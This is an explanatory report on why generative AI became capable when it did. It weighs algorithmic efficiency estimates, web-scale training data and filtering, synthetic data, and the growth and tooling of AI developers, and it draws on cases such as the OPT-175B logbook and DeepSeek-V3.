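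Small errors in the slopes become very large over that distance. If the measured gap between the two slopes is off by up to 25%, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. The total has also fallen between versions of the paper. Epoch AI quotes more than 20,000 from the earlier version, the abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, gives 6,930, and the latest version gives 3,360. The shorter extrapolation explains some of the fall. The claim that two changes account for most of the gain is more robust than the total, because it holds under the changes in slope that Gundlach and colleagues tried.

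The slopes themselves may also be inaccurate. Researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers but have hardly tried with LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might do less badly at scale. But the experiments used passages of only 128 tokens, whereas GPT-3 could read 2,048. Kaplan and colleagues found that recurrent networks fall behind mainly on the later tokens of a passage, so longer passages would probably have favoured the transformer more.

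Ho and colleagues estimated from their published models that the transformer's value was about 9.6 times, with a 90% interval of 4.3 to 34.5. That is far below what Gundlach and colleagues would predict at the scale of GPT-3 or GPT-4. Ho and colleagues' formula lets the transformer lower the loss by a fixed percentage but doesn't let it make the loss fall faster with scale, so they may have attributed much of its growing advantage to the passage of time.

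### Rates of progress and what they measure

Published rates of progress run from about 1.1 to 60 times a year, partly because they measure different things.

| Source | Gain per year | Period | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8× (1.5–64×) | 2012–2023 | Pretraining compute for the same loss, including better data |
| The same, with Whitfill's ninefold correction | about 1.1× | 2012–2023 | As above |
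| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | 2012–2023 | A list of known changes, at the growing scale of notable models, without better data |
| Gundlach's later estimate | 1.6× | 2019–2026 | Compute for the same loss in a small model, with size and data fixed |
| Epoch AI's newsletter | 10× (2–50×) | recent years | All training compute for the same ability, including post-training and better data |
| MIRI | 16–60× | 2023–2025 | Compute needed to match a score that another model has already reached |

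The yearly rate of 1.6 comes from Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, a 2026 post about a competition called the NanoGPT speedrun. Contestants try to train a 124-million-parameter model to a set loss as quickly as possible on eight GPUs, and they publish every record, so the progress is unusually well documented. The gain since GPT-2 is about 30-fold in seven years, almost all of it from using fewer FLOP rather than from running the chips more efficiently. By a much rougher estimate, better data and better use of it would raise the yearly rate to about 2.2.

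The speedrun has distortions too, because contestants can use tricks that work only for its model and target. But it suggests that the earlier experiments missed some of the gain from 2019 to 2023. The changes listed by Gundlach and colleagues predict a gain of 2.85 for that period, while the speedrun implies 6.8.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) instead estimates how quickly the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. For each of many scores on an index of model ability, the post finds the models that reached that score with less computation than any before them and draws a line through them. The median line implies that the computation needed falls by a factor of 16 a year, and an average weighted by the writer's judgement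 implies a factor of 60.

Matching an existing model is easier than being the first to reach its level, because a developer can distil a stronger model into a smaller one. The compute used to train the stronger model isn't counted in the smaller model's total. Epoch AI's newsletter cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of BERT's performance with about 3% of its training compute. MIRI's figure is therefore a good guide to how soon a model trained with less compute will match today's best, but not to how fast the best models improve.

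Anson Ho's estimate that methods become 10 times as efficient each year is a personal best guess that includes post-training, and Ho gives reasons to doubt it. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate DeepSeek's methods should be about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs look fairly similar. Better data may account for much of the remaining gain. The same newsletter also compares GPT-3 with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which does far better on MMLU with about the same training compute. That implies an efficiency gain of 2 to 5 times a year.

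There is little data on large models that would help settle this. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated progress directly from pairs of models, but it produced a very wide range of estimates and had too few models to test whether progress depends on scale. For pretraining alone, progress by a factor of about 2 to 3 a year seems a reasonable estimate. The factor is probably below 2 for models of a fixed small size, and there is no reliable estimate for post-training.

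### Whether algorithms explain the timing

The transformer appeared more than five years before ChatGPT, so it does not by itself explain why capable chatbots arrived when they did rather than around 2018. Algorithms also did not improve much faster just before the boom. Ho and colleagues compared the rate of progress before and after various dates and found a marked difference only for the start of 2017. At the average rate they estimated, algorithms would have improved by a factor of about 3.7 in the 15 months between GPT-2 and GPT-3, while training compute grew 160-fold.

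The transformer's full effects had to wait for larger training runs because its advantage grew with scale. Researchers could already see in 2017 that it was better, since it beat the best translation systems in its first paper. Gundlach and colleagues put its advantage at about 77-fold for that year's training runs. But researchers couldn't find out how much further its lead would grow without paying for larger runs.

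If the reply is right, the transformer mattered more, and the date when generative AI became capable depended more on spending. If the transformer had never existed and GPT-3's developers had used an LSTM, training would have taken 352 times the computation and cost about $1.8 billion instead of an estimated $5 million. That is more than Microsoft's whole investment in OpenAI in 2019. Training compute for the largest language models was growing fivefold a year, so developers would have needed about three and a half more years to reach that much computation. If the transformer saves only a factor of 9, as Ho and colleagues' estimate suggests, the delay is about 16 months. Both delay estimates leave out the difficulty of spreading an LSTM's sequential work over thousands of chips, which might have caused a longer delay than the extra computation.

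Chinchilla came too late to affect GPT-3. DeepMind published it in March 2022, and Epoch AI dates GPT-3.5 to the same month. Ho and colleagues estimate that, for the largest models of the time, the new rule was worth a 2- to 4-fold increase in training compute, or 5 to 10 months of growth. It may have made GPT-4 better or cheaper, but OpenAI hasn't published enough about GPT-4 to tell.

In image generation, the timing of new algorithms matches the advance in capability much more closely. The basic idea of diffusion dates from 2015, but the models produced convincing pictures only from about 2020. Researchers published latent diffusion in December 2021, and Stable Diffusion came out eight months later. DALL·E had already shown that a large transformer could generate images from captions, so that ability didn't depend on latent diffusion. But an image generator that people could run at home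 probably did, because latent diffusion reduced the computation required.

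## Training data

Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of LAION-5B, a public collection of 5.85 billion pictures with captions. Web designers had written the captions as short descriptions that software can read aloud to blind visitors, not as training data for AI. GPT-3 was likewise trained on text that people had written for each other. Developers had previously needed examples made by hand for most tasks, which kept their datasets small.

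### Learning without labels

A labelled example is an input paired with the right answer, such as a customer review marked as positive. Brown and colleagues wrote that each new task usually requires thousands to hundreds of thousands of these examples. Collecting and labelling that many is a lot of work for correcting grammar, and probably no one would do it for critiquing short stories.

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu et al., 2019), the GPT-2 paper, explains why predicting text can replace training on labeled examples. If a line contains an English sentence followed by its French translation, training on labels scores the model only on the French, while pretraining scores it on the whole line. A model that predicted all such lines perfectly would therefore also translate perfectly.

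Real web pages are messier. For example, one translation in GPT-2's training text comes from someone who hates the word "perfume" and prefers the French "parfum". Early experiments suggested that models learn tasks much more slowly from such text than from labeled examples, but there was far more text than labeled data. GPT-2 scored 55 out of 100 on CoQA, a test of questions about a passage, and matched or beat three of four earlier systems without using the 127,000 training examples that come with the test.

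OpenAI's CLIP did something similar for pictures. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes its training on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet. *Machine Learning for Brain Disorders* (2023) explains the method. CLIP turns each picture and caption into a list of numbers. Given a batch of pictures and their captions, it has to match them. Four pictures and their four captions can be paired in 16 ways, 4 of them right. Training makes the lists for the 4 right pairs more alike and the lists for the other 12 less alike.

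MS-COCO, a well-known hand-captioned dataset, has only 330,000 pictures. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) reports that CLIP scored 76.2% on ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects, without training on ImageNet's labelled examples. The previous best under that condition was 11.5%.

### Four web datasets

| Dataset | Year | Source | Size | Main way of selecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
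| WebText (GPT-2) | 2019 | Pages linked from Reddit | 8 million documents, 40 GB | Reddit users' votes |
| Filtered Common Crawl (GPT-3) | 2020 | 41 monthly crawls of the web, 2016–2019 | 570 GB, about 410 billion tokens | A program that scores pages |
| The Pile | 2021 | 22 separate collections | 825 GiB, about 260 billion tokens | Choice of collections |
| LAION-5B | 2022 | Pictures and captions in Common Crawl | 5.85 billion pairs | CLIP |

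Earlier language models were mostly trained on one kind of text, such as news or fiction. Google's BERT was trained on books and Wikipedia, according to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021). Radford and colleagues wanted more variety but distrusted Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, because much of its text made no sense. So they collected 45 million links that had earned at least three points from Reddit users' votes, in effect using the votes as a quality filter.

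The voting method quickly runs out of pages, though. Common Crawl has been collecting web pages since 2008, and by 2022 each of its roughly monthly releases covered about 3 billion of them. Web pages also contain menus, formatting and code, so developers first have to extract the text. Common Crawl supplies extracted text, but most of it isn't natural language, according to *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), the paper on Google's T5. Google's researchers kept only pages that a language detector was at least 99% sure were in English. They also considered source code unhelpful and filtered it out, but two years later Codex learned to program from source code.

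Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021), in *The Pile*, extracted the text from Common Crawl's raw pages with different software, which gave better results. Common Crawl made up only about a quarter of their collection. The rest included medical papers, program code, court opinions, patents, film subtitles and the emails of Enron, the bankrupt energy company. They added mathematics problems because they suspected that GPT-3 was bad at mathematics partly because its training data contained too little of it. Models the size of GPT-2 did better on all 22 parts of the Pile after training on it than after training on Common Crawl, which isn't too surprising, since the test text came from the same sources as the Pile's training text.

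### Filtering and deduplication

For GPT-3, Brown and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell WebText, Wikipedia and books from unfiltered web pages. It gave every page a score, where a higher score meant that the page looked more like the good examples. A random draw then decided whether the page stayed, and the rule they give works out as

chance of keeping a page = (2 − score)^−9

A page with a classifier score of 1 was always kept. The chance of being kept fell to 42% at a score of 0.9, about 3% at 0.5, and 1 in 512 at 0. This random selection kept some unusual pages that didn't resemble the classifier's examples.

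Deduplication removes repeated pages, which waste computation and make a model more likely to memorise text. Exact copies are easy to find, but websites often republish an article with small changes, so Brown and colleagues also looked for documents that overlapped heavily. This shrank their datasets by about 10% on average. They also tried to remove training text that appeared in the tests they planned to use, but a bug left some in, and they couldn't afford to train GPT-3 again.

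OpenAI trained GPT-3 more often on higher-quality text. An enlarged version of WebText made up about 4% of the tokens collected but 22% of those used in training, so training went through it almost three times. OpenAI used less than half of the filtered Common Crawl.

LAION-5B applied the same idea to pictures. Schuhmann and colleagues took about 50 billion pictures with captions, used CLIP to measure how well each caption matched its picture, and threw out about 90% of them. They ran the downloads on roughly 300 small cloud machines, each handling 10,000 links in 10 to 15 minutes. At that rate, 50 billion links take four to six months, which is feasible even for a volunteer project. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) cites an estimate that the dataset contains 700 million duplicate pictures, and researchers also found links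 to suspected images of child sexual abuse. A cleaned version from 2024 has about 5.5 billion picture-caption pairs.

Filtering training data can save a lot of computation. *DataComp-LM* reports that a model trained on carefully filtered public text scored 6.6 points higher on the MMLU exam than the previous best model with open data, and took 40% less computation to train. It roughly matched Meta's Llama 3 8B with 6.6 times less computation, though part of that saving may not be due to filtering, because Meta deliberately trained Llama 3 8B for far longer than is efficient.

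### Synthetic data and distillation

Developers can also have models write training data. In distillation, for example, a model improves by training on a larger model's output, though its architecture may be unchanged. The Transformer news article *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes distillation as routine at the major companies. It also reports Anthropic's allegation that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax trained on its models' output without permission.

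Synthetic data works best where a program can check it. A model can write thousands of solutions to mathematics problems, and the developer keeps the correct ones. *The sample efficiency black hole*, an essay on how much data AI needs, treats reinforcement learning as a version of this, because it uses computation to find good attempts for the model to learn from. This only works if the model sometimes succeeds. A model that solves a problem on average once in 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 1,000 attempts. If it succeeds on average once in a million attempts, the chance falls to 0.1%. Developers therefore first pay experts in each field to write out solutions for the model to start from.

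### Millidge's argument

In 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is progress in data. Forecasters usually measure the effect of computation and call the remaining progress "algorithmic". But Millidge could think of few recent algorithms with a large effect. The main exception was reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which also depends on good data.

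Millidge's best example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which has nearly the same design as Meta's older Llama 2 but is far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on loosely filtered web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and quiz questions. Millidge likens this to the difference between a child who wanders into an exam and one whose parents have drilled it for years. On this view, some of the gain in test scores comes from training for the tests, so the scores would overstate how much the models have improved at everything else.

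Millidge admits that the argument rests on experience in the field, and the Qwen3 example doesn't isolate the effect of data quality, because Qwen3's dataset was also bigger. In its newsletter, Epoch AI calls the argument the best case for the view but isn't sure that the numbers support it, since some studies try to leave out distilled models and synthetic data and still find very fast progress. In the argument's favor, Epoch AI notes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain.

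*The sample efficiency black hole* adds that competitors can copy data by querying a public model, but can't copy its training tricks that way. If the tricks mattered most, open models should trail the leading models by more than the roughly four months Epoch measures. But competitors can also learn the tricks from published papers and from people who change jobs, which weakens this argument.

### The experiment of Patel and Han

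Millidge had proposed a fairly simple test that trains old and new designs on old and new data with the same computation. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, and Han published a small version of it in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they picked one published model recipe and one public dataset. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the datasets from OpenWebText, a public imitation of WebText, to UltraFineWeb, a heavily filtered version of the web. They trained combinations of recipe and dataset with 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP and scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. Comparing loss would not have worked, because some datasets are easier to predict than others.

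At 10^19 FLOP, switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0, and changing the recipe gave a gain of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two thirds of the total gain.

The combined gain is smaller than the two separate gains would suggest. Patel and Han report that adding an effect of the recipe to an effect of the data accounts for 88% of the variation in scores, so the two seem nearly independent. If they were fully independent, the gains of 12.0 times and 3.7 times would multiply to 44 times. But changing both at once gave a gain of 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over the six years. Some of the improvement apparently overlaps, or the tests are too noisy to show all of it.

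The results also depend on the choice of test. The Pile did worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because patents and court opinions don't help much with general multiple-choice questions. The order might well be different on a law exam. The experiment began with GPT-2, so it doesn't cover the earlier change from recurrent networks to transformers. It also leaves out synthetic data and the expert material that companies buy.

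Patel and Han think better recipes mattered mainly because they made larger training runs possible. They also caution that many changes since 2019 keep training from breaking down or running out of memory at sizes larger than the experiment reached, so their benefits hardly show up at 10^19 FLOP. Training GPT-3 took about 31,000 times that much computation.

The other caution is that data quality may matter less for large models. Junk text takes up some of a small model's limited capacity, while a large model can absorb a lot of mediocre text and still learn from the good parts. Strict filtering may even hurt a large model, because so little text would remain that it would have to train on the same text dozens of times. Both cautions make the recipe look more important for the largest models than 3.7 against 12.0 implies, though nobody has published the same comparison at that size.

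### What had to change before the web was useful

Most of the datasets in the experiment were selected from Common Crawl, which already existed in 2008. A shortage of web pages therefore cannot explain why capable language models did not appear until 2020.

Earlier developers didn't have the compute to use much more text than they had, so larger datasets became worth collecting only as computing budgets grew. Training the first transformer, in 2017, took about 8 × 10^18 FLOP. That is enough to train a model of 260 million parameters on about 5 billion tokens, by the 6ND rule and Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. GPT-3's filter yielded around 10 billion tokens from each monthly crawl, so half of one crawl would have supplied enough text. Even GPT-2 hadn't learned all it could from WebText when its training stopped.

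Developers also had to learn to select text, but this took few resources. The classifier that filtered GPT-3's training data used logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. It needed a set of good examples, which WebText provided. Someone could probably have built a similar filter years earlier if they had wanted a model as large as GPT-3.

GPT-3 was close to the scale at which text became scarce. Chinchilla's rule implies that GPT-3's computation would have been best used on about a trillion tokens, twice what OpenAI had collected. Later developers kept much more of the web. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) lists RefinedWeb, with about 5 trillion tokens, and RedPajama, with about 30 trillion.

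The availability of data probably had more influence on when image generators appeared than on when text generators did. Stable Diffusion, released in 2022, was trained on captioned images from LAION-5B, a public dataset filtered with CLIP, which only appeared in 2021. OpenAI had its own captioned images and announced DALL·E in 2021, so the delay mainly affected developers outside the large companies.

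### How much text is left

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) estimates that training sets will be as large as the entire stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032 if current trends continue. This could happen slightly earlier if developers keep training small models on extra text to make them cheaper to run. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (2025) cites a stock of about 400 trillion tokens and 2028 as the likely date.

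A rough calculation gives a similar answer. GPT-4 used about 13 trillion tokens, a thirtieth of the 400 trillion in that stock. If training compute grows fivefold a year and developers divide the growth equally between model size and data, datasets will grow about 2.2-fold a year and reach 400 trillion tokens around the middle of 2027. But much of that text may not be worth training on. Strict filtering for RefinedWeb left only 5 trillion tokens from 15 years of Common Crawl, so better filtering also brings the limit closer.

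Villalobos and colleagues suggest that synthetic data, learning from other kinds of data and more efficient learning could keep progress going. Human learning shows that much greater efficiency is possible. *The sample efficiency black hole* estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens before adulthood, about 65,000 times fewer than GPT-4 was trained on.

The evidence for synthetic data is good in mathematics and programming, where programs can check the answers, but limited elsewhere. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* warns that synthetic text lacks the variety of human language. Sceptics interviewed by Transformer doubt that models can invent the practical knowledge that people learn at work but never write down. Patel and Han consider it an open question whether synthetic data can extend a dataset without making the model worse.

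Pretraining has not stalled so far. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the company's recent models on text kept out of training. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then began to fall again with GPT-5.3. The sample of text is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. OpenAI doesn't say how much of the recent fall came from new data and how much from larger models or better methods.

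## Developers: their number, skill and tools

The GPT-2 paper has six authors and the GPT-3 paper has 31. A fairly small group of people had to filter the web pages, write the training program and keep the hardware running, no matter how cheap the chips were or how much text was available.

Generative AI may have become capable when it did partly because more people worked on AI, because they were better trained, or because better tools let each of them do more. There is good evidence that the number of developers grew, but little evidence about their training. Better tools may have had the largest effect of the three, but that effect is hard to measure.

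### The number of researchers

The Computing Research Association's annual Taulbee Survey of North American universities is the best long record of doctorates. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) gives the survey's results for 2010 to 2022. Stanford HAI's *The 2025 AI Index Report* (2025) counts publications worldwide.

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Growth per year |
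|---|---|---|---|
| New computer science doctorates, US and Canada | 1,772 (2010) | 2,105 (2022) | 1.4% |
| New AI doctorates in known jobs, US and Canada | 154 (2010) | 362 (2022) | 7% |
| AI publications, worldwide | about 102,000 (2013) | over 242,000 (2023) | 9% |

This growth was slower than that of training compute, which rose about fivefold a year for the largest language models. Its timing also doesn't match AI's progress well. The number of new AI doctorates fell to 123 in 2015, doubled to 249 by 2019 and then dropped to 219 in 2020, the year of GPT-3. Only 61% of departments answered the 2022 survey, so the true numbers are higher, and some of the yearly changes may reflect which departments replied.

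The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* also points out that the number of doctoral graduates lags admissions by several years, so most students who entered the field because of GPT-3 were still studying when ChatGPT came out. The larger increase in doctorates came later. The association found that computer science doctorates in a fixed group of departments rose by 50.6% in the five years to 2025.

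### The move from universities to companies

Where AI researchers worked changed more than their number did. In a 2023 *Science* article, introduced in MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*, Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson argue that industry increasingly dominates computing power, large datasets and skilled researchers. They report that 21% of new AI PhDs went to industry in 2004 and almost 70% in 2020. Companies' share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021.

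According to Stanford HAI, the share of new AI PhDs going into industry rose from 40.9% in 2011 to 70.7% in 2022. Its percentages are slightly lower than those of Ahmed and colleagues for the same year because it also counts graduates who were unemployed or self-employed. The rise may since have stopped. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) gives a share of 62.75% for 2024 and describes it as flat since 2022, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier figure of 70.7%.

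Experienced researchers also moved into industry. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, a working paper that follows 42,000 AI researchers through US census records, finds that the top 1% of publishing scientists in industry earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, five times the gap in 2001. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the paper, 68% of AI researchers worked in industry by 2019, up from 48% in 2001. After moving, researchers published 65% fewer papers a year, so publication counts probably understate how much research companies were doing.

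Researchers' move from universities to companies brought skilled people to the places that had the chips, and a university group could hardly have trained GPT-3. But the move looks more like an effect of spending than a separate cause. Companies hired these people because they had already decided that AI was worth paying for. The highest industry salaries began rising sharply around the time of AlexNet in 2012, and moves out of academia sped up around 2017, when the transformer appeared.

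### How well trained they were

The evidence on how AI researchers' skill changed between 2010 and 2020 is indirect, because nobody gave them the same test in both years. Stanford HAI's *Education* reports that 10.2% of new computer science PhDs at US universities specialised in AI in 2010, 14.9% in 2020 and 19.1% in 2021. The Computing Research Association's *The AI Index* (2021) cites a survey of leading universities in which the number of undergraduate courses on building or deploying AI models doubled in four years and the number of graduate courses grew by 41.7%.

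More courses presumably meant that new employees knew the basics. But universities could hardly teach the hardest parts of a large training run, since almost none had enough chips to practise on.

### What the software frameworks did

Alex Krizhevsky wrote the code that ran AlexNet, a 2012 neural network, on two GPUs. At that time, a researcher who wanted a new kind of layer often had to work out its calculus by hand, write one program for the prediction and another for the corrections, and adapt both to the chip. A mistake in the corrections could make the network learn badly without crashing the program.

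With automatic differentiation, developers don't have to do the calculus by hand. The software records every simple operation used to compute the prediction, and has a built-in rule for how each operation's result changes with its inputs. It then goes backwards through the record and multiplies these rates of change together.

Suppose a model has one parameter, w = 2, and predicts w × 3 when the right answer is 5. The prediction is 6, the error is 1, and the loss, which is the error squared, is also 1. Working backwards from the loss, we find that the loss changes 2 × 1 = 2 times as fast as the error, and the error changes 3 times as fast as w. The loss therefore changes 2 × 3 = 6 times as fast as w. Raising w to 2.01 raises the loss by about 0.06, so training should lower w.

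One backward pass finds this number for every parameter at once and takes about twice as much computation as the prediction. Finding it by changing each parameter slightly and running the model again would take 175 billion runs for a single correction to GPT-3.

The method for automatically calculating the gradients used to train neural networks dates from around 1970, and Theano, a research tool from Montreal, offered it for GPUs by about 2010. Google's TensorFlow (2015) and Facebook's PyTorch (2017) made it much more widely used. Both came with fast, tested GPU code for common operations. In early versions of TensorFlow, a developer had to define the whole calculation before running any of it. PyTorch records the calculation as it runs, so a developer can use ordinary Python loops and pause the program to inspect a value.

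OpenAI released GPT-2's code in TensorFlow, then adopted PyTorch as its standard in January 2020. It said the switch cut the time to try out an idea in generative modelling from weeks to days. This is one company's impression of one kind of work, but even half that gain would matter far more than a 7% rise in the number of graduates.

Shared model libraries saved developers from having to rebuild a model from a paper and pay to train it again. From late 2018, Hugging Face's library let them download a trained model and adapt it with a few lines of code. This helped thousands of smaller developers but did little for companies training the largest models.

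Such a company needed software to divide one model among many chips. NVIDIA released Megatron-LM for this in 2019, and Microsoft released DeepSpeed in early 2020, a few months before GPT-3 appeared. These tools arrived much closer to the time generative AI became capable than automatic differentiation did. But their timing depended partly on the decision to spend, because there is little reason to write such software until someone wants a model too large for one machine.

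### The OPT-175B logbook

In May 2022 Meta released OPT-175B, a model with the same size and general design as GPT-3, along with the working notes of the engineers who trained it. The notes are a rare record of practical knowledge that papers usually leave out.

The engineers used 992 A100 chips. They had estimated that training would take about 33 days if nothing broke, but it took about two months. Hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts, and the team swapped out over 100 machines. At each manual restart, someone paused the run, tested the machines, removed the faulty ones and continued from the last saved copy of the model. The team estimated that the software handled about 70 other failures automatically.

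The other recurring problem was that the loss sometimes shot up instead of falling, which engineers call divergence. The engineers usually responded by going back to an earlier copy of the model and lowering the learning rate, which sets how far each correction moves the parameters. Choosing the right copy was hard. Training in 16-bit arithmetic uses a scaling factor to keep very small corrections from rounding to zero, and the engineers noticed that this factor fell sharply around the time of a divergence, so they learned to restart from a point where it still looked normal. Partway through the run, they also tried a simpler method of correcting the parameters, but progress soon stalled and they switched back.

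Training the model was still this hard even though Meta had GPT-3's published settings and better chips than OpenAI had used. That is good evidence that running a large training job takes skill beyond having the right settings and hardware. But the skill wasn't especially rare or slow to acquire, since Meta's team learned much of it during the run and then shared it publicly.

### What researchers said held them back

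In 2022, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, asked AI researchers in the United States whether people or computation limited their work. *The Main Resource is the Human*, which CSET published in 2023, reports that people were the greater limit. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) describes the survey in more detail.

In a survey, 90% of respondents rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to their most significant recent project, while 52% said the same of large amounts of compute and 51% of unique data. About half said they would first hire researchers, programmers or engineers if their budget doubled, and about a fifth said they would first buy compute. Over the previous two years, 43% had never turned down a project for lack of compute.

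The same people gave a different answer about the whole field. When Gelles and colleagues asked what had driven AI's progress over the past decade, 59% strongly agreed that it was more compute and 32% that it was more researchers. Both answers can be true, because a skilled colleague may decide whether one project succeeds, while the whole field advances as everyone's chips get faster.

The sample is also a poor guide to frontier model development. The researchers compiled contact details for about 31,000 people but received only 410 complete responses, two thirds of them from academics. Some academics, such as a robotics professor, may have enough compute for their work. Respondents who used the most compute were the most worried about being able to get more, and GPT-3's developers would have been among these heavy users.

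### Measuring the effect of developers

If some developers are more skilled than others, their models should do better than their computation and release date would predict. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked for such an advantage in 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, corrected for guessing. They fitted this equation, where y is the score as a fraction and C is training compute:

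ln(y ÷ (1 − y)) = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀(C) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

The left side is the log-odds of the score, which keeps predictions between 0% and 100%. Ten times as much compute adds 0.789 to the log-odds, enough to raise a score from 30% to about 49%. The period effect covers methods that the whole field adopted. The developer effect covers whatever else a company's models have in common, and the model effect covers the rest.

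Mertens and colleagues convert a company's effect into a compute multiplier by dividing it by 0.789 and raising 10 to the result. Microsoft's effect is 1.407, so a small developer would need about 61 times as much compute as Microsoft to get the same score. The table gives this multiplier for all ten companies, calculated from the published effects.

| Developer | Advantage over small developers | Statistically clear? |
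|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 61× | yes |
| Microsoft | 61× | yes |
| 01-AI | 23× | yes |
| xAI | 13× | no |
| OpenAI | 10× | no |
| Anthropic | 9× | no |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 7× | yes |
| Google | 6× | yes |
| Meta | 5× | weakly |
| DeepSeek | 2.3× | no |

Most of the companies best known for leading models are in the middle, but their estimates are very uncertain. Given its standard error, OpenAI's factor could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 550.

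Models from the same developer also differ greatly in efficiency. After adjusting for developer and period, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency needs 41 times as much compute to perform as well as one at the 90th percentile. On a mathematics test, it needs 186 times as much. Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation in scores and the developer about 14%, while 47% is specific to individual models and not explained by any other factor in the equation.

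At the frontier, compute matters much more. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of the best models' performance to it, with specific figures of 77% for Meta's Llama 2 70B and 88% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6% between these two models, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. Compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the change of developer 0.3. The model effect subtracted 1.3, because GPT-4.5 did worse than its estimated compute would predict.

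OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4.5's training compute, so the figure of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP is an outside estimate, and it looks high. It is 200 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which came out two years earlier. Fivefold yearly growth would give only a 25-fold increase over that time. The conclusion would still hold with 25 times GPT-4's compute, because scaling would account for about 2.2 of the 2.5.

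Without the outside estimates, the best model in the data is DeepSeek-V3. Mertens and colleagues put its training compute at 10^25.8 FLOP, which is what the 6ND rule gives if the model uses all 671 billion of its parameters for every token. It uses only 37 billion, so the real figure is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, some 18 times lower. With that correction, and the rest of the equation unchanged, compute explains only about a quarter of the gain from Llama 2 to DeepSeek-V3 instead of most of it. The quarter is only a rough guide, because correcting every model that uses just some of its parameters per token would change the equation too. Still, it suggests that the 80–90% figure depends heavily on which model counts as the frontier, and that 2.3 is too low for DeepSeek.

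### What a developer effect contains

Mertens and colleagues include high-quality datasets, fine-tuning and teacher models in the developer effect, along with engineering excellence, so the table is not a ranking of engineers.

Nvidia's Minitron 4B is the smallest model from a major developer in the data to score above 15%, and its training compute is listed as only 10^21.4 FLOP. Nvidia made it by cutting down a model with 15 billion parameters and retraining what was left by distillation. The original model was trained on 8 trillion tokens, which takes about 7 × 10^23 FLOP by the 6ND rule, some 300 times more. Minitron's figure excludes that computation. Cutting down a model well takes skill, but most of the apparent saving comes from computation Nvidia had already done to train the original.

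Microsoft's high score probably has a similar cause. Its small Phi models learned largely from textbook-like text written by OpenAI's models, so they benefited from OpenAI's training runs. Such text also resembles exam questions, and MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice exam. A developer that tunes its models for these questions will get a large effect here even if customers notice little difference.

Many of the 809 models aren't independent efforts either. About 770 of the models on the leaderboard that supplied most of the data are built on 211 base models, often by small developers who fine-tuned a larger company's model. The major developers made only 122. Each company is also compared against the small developers, so part of its advantage may come from amateurs whose fine-tuning made a good model worse.

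### DeepSeek and Meta

A better test would be to give two teams the same chips and data. Nobody has run this test, but comparing DeepSeek with Meta comes close enough to be useful.

DeepSeek's skilled engineers worked around limited hardware. After the US restricted exports of its best chips to China in 2022, NVIDIA sold Chinese customers the H800, a version of the H100 with links between chips less than half as fast. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of them in about two months. It reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for moving data, arranged the work so that chips could calculate while waiting for data from one another, and did much of the arithmetic in 8 bits. DeepSeek reported that training never diverged in a way that forced it to go back to an earlier copy of the model, something Meta's engineers had done repeatedly three years before.

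DeepSeek's V3 performed about as well as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 11 times as much computation to train. This is strong evidence that skill matters, with some reservations. V3 was trained on H800 chips, which calculate as fast as the H100, so US export restrictions were a smaller handicap than they sound. DeepSeek's cost figure of $5.6 million leaves out salaries and earlier experiments. V3 also came out 21 months after GPT-4, when much was already known about how to build such a model, and it reached an existing level of capability with less computation rather than advancing the frontier.

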